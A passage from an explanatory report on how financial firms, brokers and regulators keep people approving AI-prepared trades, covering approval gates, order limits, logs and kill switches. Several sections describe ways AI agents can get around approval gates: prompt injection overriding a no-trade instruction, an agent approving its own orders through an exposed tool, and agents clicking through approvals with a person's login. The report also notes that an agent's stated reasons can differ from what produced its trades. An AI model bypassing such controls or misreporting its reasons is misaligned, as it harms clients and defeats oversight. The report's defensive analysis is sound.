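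Sury also describes D.E. Shaw's arrangement, which is mainly about record-keeping. Trading desks build their own AI tools, while a central team enforces prompt logging and policies on model use. The logs let a compliance officer see what an employee asked and what the model returned, but they don't stop a bad trade. Sury's description doesn't include any requirement that a person approve trades.

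Bloomberg Law's *DE Shaw Raising $5 Billion in First Hedge Fund Run by Humans* (2025) reported that D.E. Shaw, which uses algorithms to trade, was raising between $3 billion and $5 billion for Cogence, its first fund in which human traders would make all the decisions. The firm told clients that investors wanted to put in more money than the fund could accept, so there is evidently demand for human decision-making. The traders could make all the decisions and still use AI for research.

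### Arca and the wealth advisers

Rron Rexha, chief executive of the registered investment adviser (RIA) Arca, said that every client gets a human adviser and that clients "do not interact with AI directly". Arca launched publicly in June 2026 with more than $1 billion in client assets and 28 staff, nine of them advisers, according to InvestmentNews' *AI-enabled RIA Arca raises $64M, works with an Anthropic client* (2026).

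Aman Singh, Arca's lead AI engineer, says in Latent Space's *Agents Prompt People* that the firm's agents can analyse, propose and carry out some tasks alone, but that a human adviser handles trading and every other movement of money. A task can last up to ten days because it keeps stopping for decisions and handoffs between people. A memory system records what has happened for each client, what should happen next and who is responsible for it.

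Singh says the safety restrictions are "fully deterministic" and take the decision "off the agent's hands". In other words, ordinary software with fixed rules blocks the action, whatever the model produces. A written instruction not to trade would be weaker, because the agent might misread it or follow a contrary instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document. Arca says it checks for this kind of attack, known as prompt injection.

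In *The agent can prepare the decision without owning it (Arca)* (2026), AI governance consultant Mark Neely welcomes the design because it does not rely on an adviser staying alert late on the ninth day of a task. But he doubts that it secures an independent decision. The adviser receives a finished plan, with the evidence already selected and the options already ranked, and so is "deciding inside a frame the agent built". For example, if the agent proposes two ways of selling shares to pay a client's large tax bill, the adviser can choose freely between them and never consider a short-term loan.

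Long before AI agents existed, advisers relied on plans that junior staff had prepared, so the problem is not entirely new. But junior staff learn to recognise a bad plan by preparing plans themselves. Neely worries that if agents do this work, the person who approves the plan may eventually be the one with the least practice. Singh says that at Arca "agents prompt people more than people prompt agents", which suggests that the software already sets much of an adviser's agenda.

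Other wealth firms set different limits on AI. InvestmentNews contrasts Arca with Range, a start-up whose chief executive plans to replace its advisers with AI over the coming years. A custodian, the institution that holds a client's assets and carries out the adviser's instructions, can also restrict software to reading the accounts. InvestmentNews reports that Schwab, one of Arca's custodians, still limits AI to read-only access, although it backs Nevis, a company that wants agents that can move money. An adviser can't override such a limit, but the custodian can lift it even if the adviser and client change nothing.

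Most wealth firms seem to want something less ambitious than automatic investing. Digital Wealth News' *Wealth Management Becomes Financial AI Proving Ground* finds that many of the most mature systems help advisers with documentation, scheduling, research and record-keeping. Ready-made agents are also becoming easier to get. Anthropic released ten templates in May 2026 for work ranging from pitch decks to compliance screening, according to InvestmentNews' *As Anthropic deepens its push into finance, RIA execs draw lines* (2026).

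*Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that major US banks are moving beyond this kind of support and assigning agents to jobs in trading, treasury (the management of a bank's own cash and funding) and wealth management, with advisory work next. A job in trading could range from reconciling records to placing orders.

### The case for approving the model

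Trading volume gives systematic managers a practical reason not to have a person approve each trade. Forterre put Man Group's annual trading volume at about $9 trillion, or roughly $36 billion per trading day. That equals 3,000 trades the size of the $12 million manufacturer sale. A person who spent twenty seconds on each would need almost 17 hours.

The volume of trades makes it impractical to approve each one, but that does not mean approving the model is enough. A better argument for approving the model is statistical. Suppose a signal predicts the direction of a price correctly 53% of the time. A reviewer can learn almost nothing from one wrong prediction, since the signal will be wrong 47% of the time even when it works as intended. Over 10,000 independent trades, however, a worthless signal would be right about 5,000 times, give or take 50, so 5,300 correct predictions would be strong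 evidence of skill. Real trades overlap and influence one another, which weakens the evidence, but a committee that examines thousands of them still learns far more than a manager who looks at one.

On this view, a manager who overrules individual trades will often make the results worse by discarding good trades along with bad ones, unless the manager has information that the model lacks, such as the reason for the manufacturer's unpaid bills. The argument is much stronger for a fund with hundreds of small positions, where occasional mistakes largely cancel out, than for a fund with 4% of its money in one company, where a single mistake matters and a person has time to read the filing.

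A model still needs supervision after it is approved. The CFA Institute post, which treats design as the critical decision, proposes that investment committees "shift oversight from trades to trajectories". For an agent that rebalances a global equity portfolio, the committee would regularly review how often the agent operates close to its limits and where people have overridden it. An agent that is always at its maximum position size may be taking as much risk as the rules permit, which no single trade would show. The post also recommends testing the system under stress and in rare events, and separating the people who design an agent from those who run it, so that no team can quietly increase the agent's autonomy.

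AI makes it easy to test many ideas, and some worthless ones will look good by chance. If a system tests 1,000 worthless signals and accepts any result that chance would produce only 5% of the time, about 50 will pass. Sury proposes registering the hypothesis in advance, testing it on data not used to develop it, and correcting for the number of tests. Man Numeric's ban on reversing a signal helps with registering hypotheses in advance. The correction only works if the firm counts the ideas it discarded as well as those that reached the committee.

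The other difficulty is that a committee's approval applies only to the system it examined. Code that people have read line by line will keep following the same rule, but a language model that reasons afresh about each trade may respond unpredictably to unfamiliar news, and its supplier may replace it with a new version. It is therefore easier to argue that oversight is adequate for AlphaGPT's signals than for a fund that consults a language model while it trades, unless that fund repeats its tests whenever the model changes. A kill switch is useful if the system starts to behave wildly, but less useful if nobody notices that it has been making slightly bad decisions for six months.

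St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders are sceptical about handing over their work to AI, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an obvious interest in keeping that work, but the point about relationships has some support from Fernando, who observed that markets such as securitised credit (bundles of loans sold to investors) often rely on spoken negotiation. The change is closer in markets that already trade electronically. For example, the systematic manager Acadian combines AI-driven execution with human oversight, according to Lyudvig (2026) in *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading*.

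Collier is more optimistic than the traders. Asked whether agents might research, test and even execute ideas without a person driving every step, Collier said this was "not too far away at all", but the example Collier then gave went only as far as the investment committee. Collier also said that the firm's main bottleneck was the organisational change needed to move quickly but safely, and that the industry does not yet have firm answers on much of this work.

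### How far can an outsider check these statements?

Investment firms have reasons to make their AI sound advanced. When a large sovereign client invited Man Group to speak at a London event, the firm's president spoke for about 5% of the time and Collier for the other 95%, according to Euromoney's *Man’s Desmyter on what asset allocators want today*. A manager with little to say about technology would have struggled with that audience. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) recommends taking claims of AI adoption with "a pinch of salt", because the industry has no clear definition of the term and no good way to measure the return on the investment.

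Suppliers have the same incentive. When Man Group and Anthropic announced their partnership, they said that Claude would operate "between raw datasets and investment decisions", which leaves the decision to someone else. But an Anthropic executive quoted in Hedgeweek spoke of "synthesising financial data into actionable decisions", as if the decision were the model's output. Investors could form different ideas of who decides, depending on which statement they read.

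Legal documents tend to be cautious, partly because regulators can penalise false claims about AI. On Bridgewater's website, *AIA Labs* says the firm is building "an artificial investor" that aims to match or exceed human experts across everything investors do. *Risks Associated with Use of AI Tools*, on the same site, warns that the tools' outputs "will inevitably contain a degree of inaccuracy and error", which may be material. The two statements are consistent, since human experts also make errors, but neither indicates how often the tools are wrong.

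Bridgewater's research is more informative than its marketing or its warnings. In a study of six tasks in judging financial text, Bridgewater found that versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged only about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. The firm's investors did much better, and more detailed instructions from experts improved the models' performance at sorting news articles. The accuracy figure can help a client judge how much work is left for a reviewer, but it applies only to those tasks and models.

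The statements also differ in what evidence an investor could ask to see. Arca's is the easiest to test, because an engineer could tell an agent to transfer money from a dummy account and see whether the software blocks it. Man Group could show the committee's minutes and the records of its code reviews, including the signals it rejected. D.E. Shaw could produce its prompt logs, and Bridgewater could demonstrate its kill switch. An investor cannot test Forterre's "humans in the loop" until the firm specifies who approves what. The Dutch manager Robeco (2026) lists "human sign-off" among the things that may distinguish managers' use of agents, but an investor cannot test that either, because Robeco does not specify what a person signs off on.

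The number of firms with an AI policy is a poor guide to how many commit to human approval. AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds, lists a staff policy on generative AI among the lessons from firms that lead in the technology, and warns of "shadow adoption", in which employees use AI tools without their firm's approval. Such a policy might set out which tools staff can use and what data they can enter without covering who approves trades.

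Institutional Investor's *Agents on the Org Chart* illustrates the problem with a fictional $2 billion hedge fund that shows a pension fund its new organisational chart. One AI agent drafts trade ideas, another monitors risk against limits, and a third reconciles positions and writes client reports. Each reports to a human. The chart does not show what permissions the agents have or how closely their managers watch them, even though it looks reassuring. Angelo Calvello, who wrote the article, wants investors to ask about both and find out whether the kill switch works.

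Investors usually put such questions in a due diligence questionnaire, which the manager completes before the investors commit money. But Cambridge Associates' *ODD in Focus* notes that managers' client-facing teams may use AI to answer these questionnaires. A pension fund that asks how a manager supervises its AI may receive an answer drafted by AI, so it has good reason to ask for the logs and a demonstration too.

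## How is a ban on unapproved trades built into the software?

A firm that forbids its AI to trade without a person's approval needs several controls to enforce the ban, because each one stops only some failures. Most of these controls are ordinary parts of trading software. The sale of the manufacturer's shares shows how they work together. In this version of the example, the model reads the filing and prepares an order to sell 120,000 shares, the portfolio manager approves it, and a trader releases it to the market.

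### Reading without trading

The model first needs the filing and the fund's positions. The firm can supply both through a read-only connection, which returns data but accepts no changes. SnapTrade, a service that links apps to brokerage accounts, offers AI assistants a connection that "cannot place trades, move money, or change account settings". A read-only connection prevents the model from selling anything, but the model can still misread the filing or have access to more data than it needs. Robinhood, for example, lets a connected agent trade in only one account but read all of the customer's accounts, including account numbers and order histories.

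A connection without trading permission can still let an AI assistant do more than read data. The broker Webull labels each tool it offers to outside AI assistants as "Trading" or "Non-Trading". The non-trading tools include one that publishes a post on Webull's community pages under the customer's account, so an assistant without trading permission could still recommend a share publicly.

The next control is to give the model no trading credentials. Software needs a credential, such as a secret key, to show an order management system that it may place orders. Many brokers connect AI assistants through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which the broker's server offers a defined list of tools. If no tool on the list places orders, the model cannot place one through that connection, whatever text it produces. At Interactive Brokers, the client logs in on the broker's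 own screen, and the AI platform never receives the password.

A firm could instead leave the order tool connected and instruct the model never to use it without the manager's approval. The model would probably comply most of the time, but the filing, the news and the manager's questions also affect its output. It might treat "we should get this down to 2.5%" as approval, or a prompt injection might override the instruction. If the model broke the rule once in every 1,000 orders, a firm that placed 2,400 orders in a day could expect two or three unapproved trades. Withholding permission works whether or not the model complies, which is why Arca blocks transfers with ordinary software.

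Approvals given in a chat window can also be enforced by the broker's software or left to the model. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places it. An agent with both tools can show the customer a preview and wait for a "yes" before placing the order. Unless the broker's own software also requires that answer, the safeguard depends on the model waiting for it every time.

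Withholding a permission closes only one route from the model to the market. A model that can run code on an employee's computer might find a trading key in a file there, or use a web page where the employee is already logged in. Engineers therefore have to check every route.

### Staged orders and automatic limits

The system now prepares the order to sell 120,000 of the manufacturer's shares for the equity fund today, at no less than $98 each. The order is staged, so it cannot reach the market yet. Webull's hosted service works this way. An assistant can create, list and revoke pending order instructions, but the customer must confirm each one in Webull's app or desktop program. Webull lists no tool that lets the assistant confirm an instruction.

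Staging stops a bad recommendation from becoming a trade by itself, but the recommendation can still influence the manager, who sees an order with the quantity already entered and may find it easier to accept that quantity than to work out another. This is a particular concern if models are worse at choosing how much to trade than at predicting which way prices will move. *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026) describes an experiment in which the investment firm Elm Wealth gave four models historical newspaper front pages and asked them to make simulated trades. Claude and ChatGPT were relatively good at predicting which way markets moved, but the models generally took too much risk.

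The order management system then applies its automatic limits. Some are hard blocks, which the user cannot override. If a fund owns 320,000 shares and may not sell more than it owns, a hard block would stop an order to sell 420,000. Others are soft blocks, which warn the user but allow an override. A firm might use a soft block for any order larger than a fifth of the shares normally traded in a day, because such an order could be either a mistake or deliberate.

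Hard blocks that are too strict stop legitimate trades, so staff press for exceptions. Soft blocks that appear too often become routine, and people click through them, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022 before selling far more than intended.

A limit on each order does not limit the total an agent can trade. Webull offers a second connection, which customers install on their own computers and which can place orders directly. Its default settings cap each order at $10,000 and 1,000 shares. At $100 a share, the dollar cap would block the manufacturer sale as a single order but allow it as 1,200 orders of 100 shares each. A firm that wants to limit the damage from a faulty agent also needs limits for each security, account and day.

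Like the misread filing, an error in the quantity could get past these limits. If 120,000 shares became 210,000, the fund would still own enough to complete the sale.

### Tying the approval to the order

The order now waits at the approval gate, where the manager can approve, reject or change it. If the manager does not respond, the order should lapse.

An approval is of little use if the order can change afterwards, so the approval has to specify each important term. If the software records only that the manager approved "the manufacturer sale", a typing mistake, a software fault or a late revision by the model could raise the quantity to 210,000, and the record would still seem to cover the larger order.

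| Term | What the manager approves | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The manufacturer's ordinary shares | The fund could sell a company with a similar name |
| Side | Sell | Buying 120,000 shares would raise the holding to 5.5% of the fund |
| Quantity | 120,000 | Selling 210,000 would cut the holding to about 1.4%, not 2.5% |
| Price limit | No lower than $98 | A limit of $89 could reduce the proceeds by up to a further $1.08 million |
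| Account | The $800 million equity fund | The order could go to a fund that does not own the shares |
| Expiry | 4 p.m. today | The sale could happen tomorrow, after news that removes the reason for it |

Engineers can enforce these terms with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from data. With a well-designed hash, any change to the data in practice produces a different code. When the manager approves the sale, the software writes the terms in a fixed format, calculates their hash and stores it with the manager's identity and the time. Just before release, it recalculates the hash from the outgoing order. If the quantity has changed to 210,000, the hashes don't match, so the approval is void and the order returns to the gate.

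The software also has to check that the approval hasn't expired. It must mark the approval as used, because otherwise one approval could release the sale twice and the fund would sell 240,000 shares. If a trader splits the sale into smaller orders, the software must check that they total no more than 120,000 shares.

*ibkr-agent-gateway*, an open-source program for connecting agents to Interactive Brokers accounts, uses some of these ideas. It creates an approval only for an unexpired order preview stored by its server. It also refuses a request that reuses an earlier request's key with different inputs. However, the program can offer a tool for creating approvals over MCP, the same kind of connection that an AI agent uses. If a firm gave its agent permission to use this tool, the agent could approve its own orders, and every later check would pass.

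The approval screen should take its figures directly from the staged order. If it shows the model's description instead, such as "a small trim", the manager might approve an order that doesn't match the description. Ledger, which makes devices for authorising cryptocurrency transactions, moves approval from the computer to a separate device. An AI agent can prepare a transaction, but the user must physically confirm it on the device.

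All this ensures that the fund sells what the manager approved. It does nothing to ensure that the manager read the filing.

### Release by a named person

At many firms, one person approves the trade and another releases the order. Each needs an individual login, preferably with a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. If a trading desk shares a login, the firm cannot later establish who released the order, so a promise that a named person will approve trades means little.

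A firm can also require a second approver for large or unusual orders, such as those above $10 million. This makes it harder for one careless or dishonest person, or someone with a stolen password, to complete a trade. The software should apply the threshold to the day's total in each security, since two sales of $6 million would otherwise avoid it. It should also prevent the same person from giving both approvals.

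The value of a second approver depends on how independently the two people work. Suppose each would miss one bad order in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, one bad order in 25 will get past both. But if the second approver reads the same two-sentence summary and assumes the first has checked the filing, close to one in five could still get through. A firm can reduce this risk by hiding the first approver's decision until the second has decided, or by asking the second to start from the filing.

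### The log and the means of shutdown

The log lets the firm find out afterwards what happened, but it does not stop a trade. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists ten kinds of record that help a reviewer reconstruct a trading agent's decision, including the inputs with their arrival times, the model version, and who approved, overrode or escalated each order and why. Each order should also link to its rationale, the check against the fund's mandate and the authorisation. None of the academic studies the paper reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

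Ren and colleagues treat an agent's explanation of a trade as weak evidence, because its stated reasons can differ from the process that produced the trade. In their fictional example, an agent's records show 3,000 Nvidia shares while the broker's statement shows 2,800. A log written by the agent could repeat its mistakes, so the order management system should write the log and the agent should be unable to change it. For the manufacturer sale, the log should contain the terms on the screen, any changes the manager made and any warnings that someone overrode. Some products leave logging to the user. For example, Webull's locally installed connection keeps no audit log file unless the customer turns it on.

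Stopping an AI agent and stopping its orders are different actions, so shutdown is less simple than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. At Interactive Brokers, a client can revoke an AI's access at any time, but this does not automatically cancel pending or partly completed orders. If the manager discovered the note about the acquisition after the fund had sold 70,000 of the 120,000 shares, revoking the model's access would leave the order for the other 50,000 in the market until someone cancelled it. To recover the 70,000 already sold, the fund would have to buy them back at the current market price.

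The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken offers a "dead man's switch", which cancels all open orders if an AI agent's process goes silent, according to Kraken's *Your agent can trade now*. This helps if the agent crashes, but not if it keeps running and placing bad orders. Cancelling everything can also remove orders that protect the account, such as an instruction to sell if a price falls too far. A firm must therefore decide in advance which orders a shutdown should cancel and who may trigger one.

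### Batch approval and standing permission

Approving orders one by one becomes impractical when a firm has many clients. Suppose a wealth adviser manages 300 accounts and a change of strategy requires eight orders in each, or 2,400 in total. Approving them at 20 seconds each would take 13 hours and 20 minutes. At three minutes each, which might be enough to look at the client's circumstances, it would take 120 hours, or three working weeks.

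The usual solution is batch approval, in which a person approves many prepared orders together. If the same eight securities change in every account, the adviser can consider eight investment decisions and then look at the unusual accounts. One client might have a large taxable gain, another might need cash next month, and a third might have forbidden sales of a family company's shares. If the adviser spends 15 minutes on each of the eight decisions and three minutes on each of 48 unusual orders, the work takes four hours and 24 minutes. That is about a third of the time needed to glance at every order, and it probably involves more thought.

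Approving every order separately is not always more careful than approving a batch. But an adviser who approves a batch sees only the exceptions the software has flagged. If nobody recorded the third client's instruction, that client's order will look like the other 299. The approval must also cover the complete list, with one hash for all 2,400 orders, so that nobody can add an order or change a quantity afterwards.

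Standing permission goes further than batch approval because the person approves orders that do not yet exist. The adviser can inspect only the rules, whereas in a batch they could in principle inspect every quantity before approval. The rules should limit the securities, the size of each order, the daily total and the acceptable prices, and should have an end date.

Some standing permissions leave the AI little to decide. For example, one instruction that Interactive Brokers suggests for its autonomous mode is to close any stock position that falls 15% below its cost. A client can work out in advance what would trigger a sale and what the AI would sell. In contrast, Robinhood suggests asking an agent to build a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain", which leaves the model to choose the companies and amounts. Even an exact rule can commit more money than a client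 expects. If a client used another Robinhood example, buying $100 of a stock every time it falls by 2% or more in a day, and that happened on 30 days, the agent would spend $3,000 unless the client had also capped the total.

### Brokers that connect to clients' own AI

Brokers that let clients connect their own AI assistants have had to decide which of these forms of approval to require. These clients have no compliance department or second approver, so the broker's software and default settings matter more than they would at a fund.

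Scalable Capital, a Munich-based bank, opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other assistants on 25 August 2026. Its announcement says that clients approve trades and savings plans before execution (Scalable Capital, 2026). Before each trade, the client receives information with an individual reference and must explicitly confirm that information. Scalable Capital's *Agentic Investing* places the approval in the bank's own app, which is a stronger check than a "yes" in the assistant's chat window. The bank also doesn't let the assistant make withdrawals. A savings plan is still a mild form of standing permission, since the client approves it once and it then invests regularly, but its terms are fixed at the start.

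Interactive Brokers began with a similar rule and then loosened it. In August 2026, the broker still promised in *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* that "Instructions never become orders automatically." It introduced Autonomous Trading in October, according to the comparison site DayTrading.com's *Best Brokers For AI Agent Trading In 2026* (2026). The promise still describes the standard mode, but a client who read it in August might not know that it no longer covers the whole service.

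To use the autonomous mode, a client must first make at least ten trades over two weeks, approving each order. Ten trades give the client some experience but only weak evidence about the AI. If an assistant made a serious mistake in 5% of its orders, it would still have a 60% chance of placing ten in a row without one. The limits on the account offer firmer protection. The AI trades in a separate partition with only the cash the client has moved there, and it cannot borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks. Interactive Brokers also says it slows the AI's orders.

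Robinhood likewise keeps the agent's trading in a dedicated account. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes its newer in-app agents as having approvals "turned on by default". The broker also plans to let agents research and trade continuously or on a schedule. An outside agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. The comparison site Finder reports that Robinhood is still introducing trade approvals for outside agents, so some customers do not yet have them. By Robinhood's count, about 200,000 customers had opened the dedicated accounts, with more than $1.6 billion of trading between them, or roughly $8,000 each.

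Public, another US broker, relies mainly on standing permission. The customer describes a strategy in ordinary language, and the software translates it into one or more confirmation screens. It is sensible to ask for approval at this point, because the customer can check the terms instead of trusting that the model has interpreted the request correctly. But under Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*, once the customer activates the agent, the broker will not give advance notice of a transaction or wait for confirmation. Transactions can include money transfers as well as trades, and the agent keeps running until the customer or Public pauses or ends it.

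Public keeps the AI inside its own app, according to Finder, but it also offers a connection for outside assistants. Claude can use this connection to place orders "straight from a conversation", according to Public's instructions for developers. Public's list of tools labels those that place, replace or cancel orders ["Write (Destructive)"], which warns users and developers but does not itself block an order.

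Whether an AI assistant needs confirmation to trade through Webull can depend on which of two connections the customer chooses. The hosted one waits for confirmation in Webull's app, while the locally installed one can place an order as soon as the assistant requests it. The trading-technology supplier B2BROKER has the same difference within a single platform. Its built-in chat asks the user to confirm each trade, but B2BROKER's *Full-access safety* warns that an agent with a full-access connection can place, cancel and close orders without confirmation. A company's statement that "our AI asks before it trades" could therefore be true of only one route.

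SoFi's Composer gives AI less discretion. According to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* (2026), it runs predefined rules that the user has reviewed and backtested, so the user gives standing permission for a strategy, not for an agent's later decisions. *Best Brokers For AI Agent Trading In 2026* states in one place that every moomoo trade needs manual confirmation and in another that approval is "usually manual". It also reports that Coinbase lets an outside agent trade within limits the user sets, so some trades need no separate approval.

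| Broker and route | Approval of each order? | Standing permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable Capital | Yes, in the bank's app | Only for savings plans with set terms |
| Interactive Brokers, standard | Yes, the client submits each order | No |
| Interactive Brokers, autonomous | No | Yes, within a funded partition |
| Robinhood, in-app agents | By default | Possible if the customer turns approvals off |
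| Robinhood, outside agents | Depends on the customer's settings and instructions | Yes, within a dedicated account |
| Public, in-app agents | No, one confirmation activates the agent | Yes, until someone pauses or ends it |
| Webull, hosted | Yes, in Webull's app or desktop program | No |
| Webull, locally installed | Not required by the connection | Yes, within caps on each order |
| SoFi Composer | No, the user reviews the strategy | Yes, for predefined rules |
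| moomoo | Usually | Unclear |
| Coinbase | Depends on the user's limits | Yes, within those limits |

These differences have little effect on who bears the losses. Scalable Capital requires approval of every trade, but it does not review or monitor the client's agent and leaves the investment risk with the client. Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for whatever the agent does, and LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) notes that they treat the agent's investment decisions as the user's own. Finder found that the terms of Webull, Public and SoFi do the same. The broker tastytrade makes clients solely responsible for reviewing the AI's output and orders. Public also limits its liability for many kinds of loss to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, as far as the law allows.

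Brokers can reasonably defend these terms because the customer chooses the AI, and the broker cannot inspect its reasoning or control its updates. But the broker decides whether approvals are on by default, how large an order the agent may place and whether permissions expire. The customer also may not have made every decision that the contract attributes to them. If an agent picks a little-known company and buys its shares overnight, the customer may first learn of the decision from a notification.

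### Ways around the gate

An approval gate can fail even when its software works perfectly, because an order may avoid it or arrive under the wrong identity.

The most direct way around the ban is for an agent to use a person's own login. Some agents can operate a web browser, reading the screen and clicking buttons as a person would. Interactive Brokers warns that clients who link such an agent give it "full control of your account, without any controls or limits". None of the restrictions on the official connection would then apply. Similarly, if a fund's portfolio manager asked a desktop assistant to "clear the approvals queue", the assistant could click the button thirty times and the log would record each click as the manager's approval.

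A firm can make it harder for an agent to release trades without approval by giving each agent its own identity, with fewer permissions than the employee it works for. It can also require a fresh confirmation for each release, on a separate device that the agent cannot operate. A login check at the start of the day is not enough, because the agent can then use the logged-in session.

Vague approvals are harder to detect because a person really did give them. Suppose a manager agrees to an agent's proposal to "reduce exposure where appropriate" in several holdings that look weak. The manager expects to see specific trades first, but the agent sells shares in five companies. The manager never approved the companies, quantities or prices. A gate that accepts only complete orders prevents this, because a general "yes" contains no terms to hash. Standing permission creates the same problem unless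 its limits are equally specific.

The remaining gap requires no technical access, because the manager can type a model's recommendation into an order by hand. The software treats that order as the manager's own. If the approval gate applies only to orders staged by an AI, this one never reaches it, and the log contains no link to the model's memo. Copying by hand also brings new risks, such as typing 210,000 by mistake. An employee could bypass the gate in the same way by uploading a spreadsheet of hundreds of AI-generated orders.

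FINRA's suggestion of keeping agents away from trading systems does not stop a person from retyping an AI's recommendation as an order. A firm can ask staff to record whether an AI proposed the security, the direction or the amount, and compare their answers with the logs of its AI tools, but that will miss anyone who used a personal account on a phone. Sending every order through the same gate at least ensures that a retyped recommendation gets the same checks as an order staged by an AI.

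## What do regulators expect of the human reviewer?

Few financial regulators require a person to approve every trade that an AI prepares. Their binding rules mostly predate language models and apply regardless of the tools a firm uses. Under these rules, a firm must supervise its business, take care over its advice and avoid misleading its clients. The phrase "human in the loop" appears mainly in guidance, where regulators describe what they consider sensible. A firm can usually depart from guidance if it complies with the underlying rule in another way.

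### US brokers

FINRA's supervision rule, Rule 3110, requires US brokerage firms to have a registered principal, a supervisor who has passed a qualifying exam, review their transactions and document the review in writing. The principal does not have to approve each trade in advance, and can instead review trades afterward and concentrate on the riskier ones. This duty of human review existed long before language models.

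In its oversight report for 2026, FINRA (2025) confirms that the rule applies to firms that use generative AI. It says that firms developing agents may wish to consider where to put a human in the loop and how to track and restrict what an agent does. It also suggests that people regularly check a model's outputs for errors and bias, and that firms log prompts, outputs and the model version used. FINRA lists agents that act "without human validation and approval" among the risks, but does not tell firms to require that approval. It also warns readers not to infer that any practice going beyond existing rules is compulsory.

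FINRA's report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific about agents. Almazora reports that a quarter of member firms now tell FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA is concerned that agents can drift beyond their intended scope and compound errors that began as hallucinations. It suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, giving them narrow access to other systems, logging their activity in detail and making clear who has the authority to shut an agent down.

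These suggestions mostly restrict the agent and require little of the reviewer. Taken literally, the advice on trading systems would rule out the staged order in the manufacturer example, because the model writes that order into the order management system. But a manager could still retype the model's recommendation without opening the filing. Shutdown authority does involve a person, but it helps only if that person has already noticed that something is wrong.

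### The adviser's duty of care

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, US investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to serve their clients' best interest and take proper care over their advice. A client cannot waive this duty entirely. In a 2019 interpretation, the SEC explained that an adviser must investigate an investment well enough not to base its advice on "materially inaccurate or incomplete information".

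This standard applies to the misread filing. The model missed the note about the acquisition, so its recommendation rested on incomplete information. A wrong recommendation alone would not put the adviser in breach, because the duty is to investigate reasonably and a careful analyst can also miss a note. But if the firm had never tested the model on company accounts and its only check was a manager's twenty-second look at a summary, it would struggle to show that anyone had investigated at all. The duty does not explicitly require a person to investigate, so a firm with strong evidence that its model reads filings accurately might argue that the model's work plus a light human check was reasonable.

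SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026) that firms must answer for what their AI tools do and tell investors how they use them. He also said that the SEC would not dictate which models firms choose.

The SEC's examiners, who inspect advisers and brokers, publish a list of priorities each year. The list creates no rules, but it indicates what a firm may have to show. For fiscal 2026, examiners planned to check whether firms' claims about AI were accurate and whether firms had adequate procedures to supervise its use, including in trading (Mayer Brown, 2025). *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026) cites the law firm MoFo's observation that the new list gives more weight to how firms protect themselves against AI-enabled threats, such as a faked voicemail from the chief executive.

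Examiners will still look at how advisers arrive at recommendations. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* that they will check whether a product's costs, volatility and ease of sale fit the client's profile and objectives. An adviser who passed on a model's recommendation would have to answer the same questions as one who did the analysis by hand. The SEC has been firmer with its own staff. Hunter notes that its new handbook for examiners says AI should supplement their judgement, not replace it. The SEC has not made this principle a rule for advisers.

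### When the reviewer is the customer

Regulators' expectations are least clear for brokers whose customers connect their own AI agents, because the human reviewer may then be a member of the public. On 23 June 2026, Foster, Sherman and five other House Democrats sent Atkins 13 questions about such agents (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They pointed out that brokers' disclosures disclaim any control, supervision or auditing of the agents, and asked whether this changes the brokers' legal duties. They also asked whether the SEC had required or recommended trade approval procedures, limits on order size or transaction logs, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser.

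The lawmakers asked for written answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public reply by 13 August. It notes that the letter does not compel an answer, since its signatories belong to the minority party, and that agencies often reply privately or late. Its more useful point is that Atkins's principle that firms answer for the tools they deploy leaves it unclear who deployed the agent when one company supplies the model, another supplies the brokerage account and the customer links the two.

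Regulation Best Interest, the SEC's conduct standard for brokers, applies when a broker recommends something to a retail customer, but not when customers choose their own trades. If an outside agent counts as the customer's own tool, the broker has made no recommendation, and nobody with a professional duty has to consider whether the trade suits the customer. The broker must still comply with the SEC's market access rule, which requires automatic controls against orders that are plainly erroneous in price or size, but those controls would not catch an order for an unsuitable share if its price and size looked normal.

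In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on predictive data analytics that would have made brokers and advisers deal with conflicts of interest built into technology that steers investors. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Foster and Sherman want the SEC to return to the subject. A rule on conflicts would address an agent that favours its developer's products, but it would do little about an agent that simply misreads a filing.

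### Hong Kong's check before the client sees it

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) has gone further than US regulators in describing what the reviewer should do. Its circular on generative AI language models, dated 12 November 2024 and effective immediately, generally treats using a model to give clients investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk. A licensed firm that does this should have a human in the loop review the output for factual accuracy before the client receives it.

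For high-risk uses, the SFC also expects the firm to validate the model, keep monitoring its performance, and test whether differently worded prompts with the same meaning produce similar answers. The firm should tell clients that they are dealing with AI whose output may be inaccurate. Senior management must ensure that suitably qualified people oversee the model throughout its use. A circular is not legislation, but the SFC can consider a firm's failure to meet its expectations when judging whether the firm is fit to hold a licence.

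The circular gives the reviewer a specific but limited task. In the manufacturer example, the statement that unpaid bills rose during the quarter is accurate, and a reviewer could confirm it from the balance sheet in under a minute. The mistake is in the explanation. To find it, the reviewer would have to ask why the total rose, which goes beyond comparing a number with its source. The SFC's high-risk category also concerns output for clients, so a memo that goes only to a fund's own portfolio manager does not clearly fall within it, even if the manager then trades millions of dollars of clients' money based on the memo.

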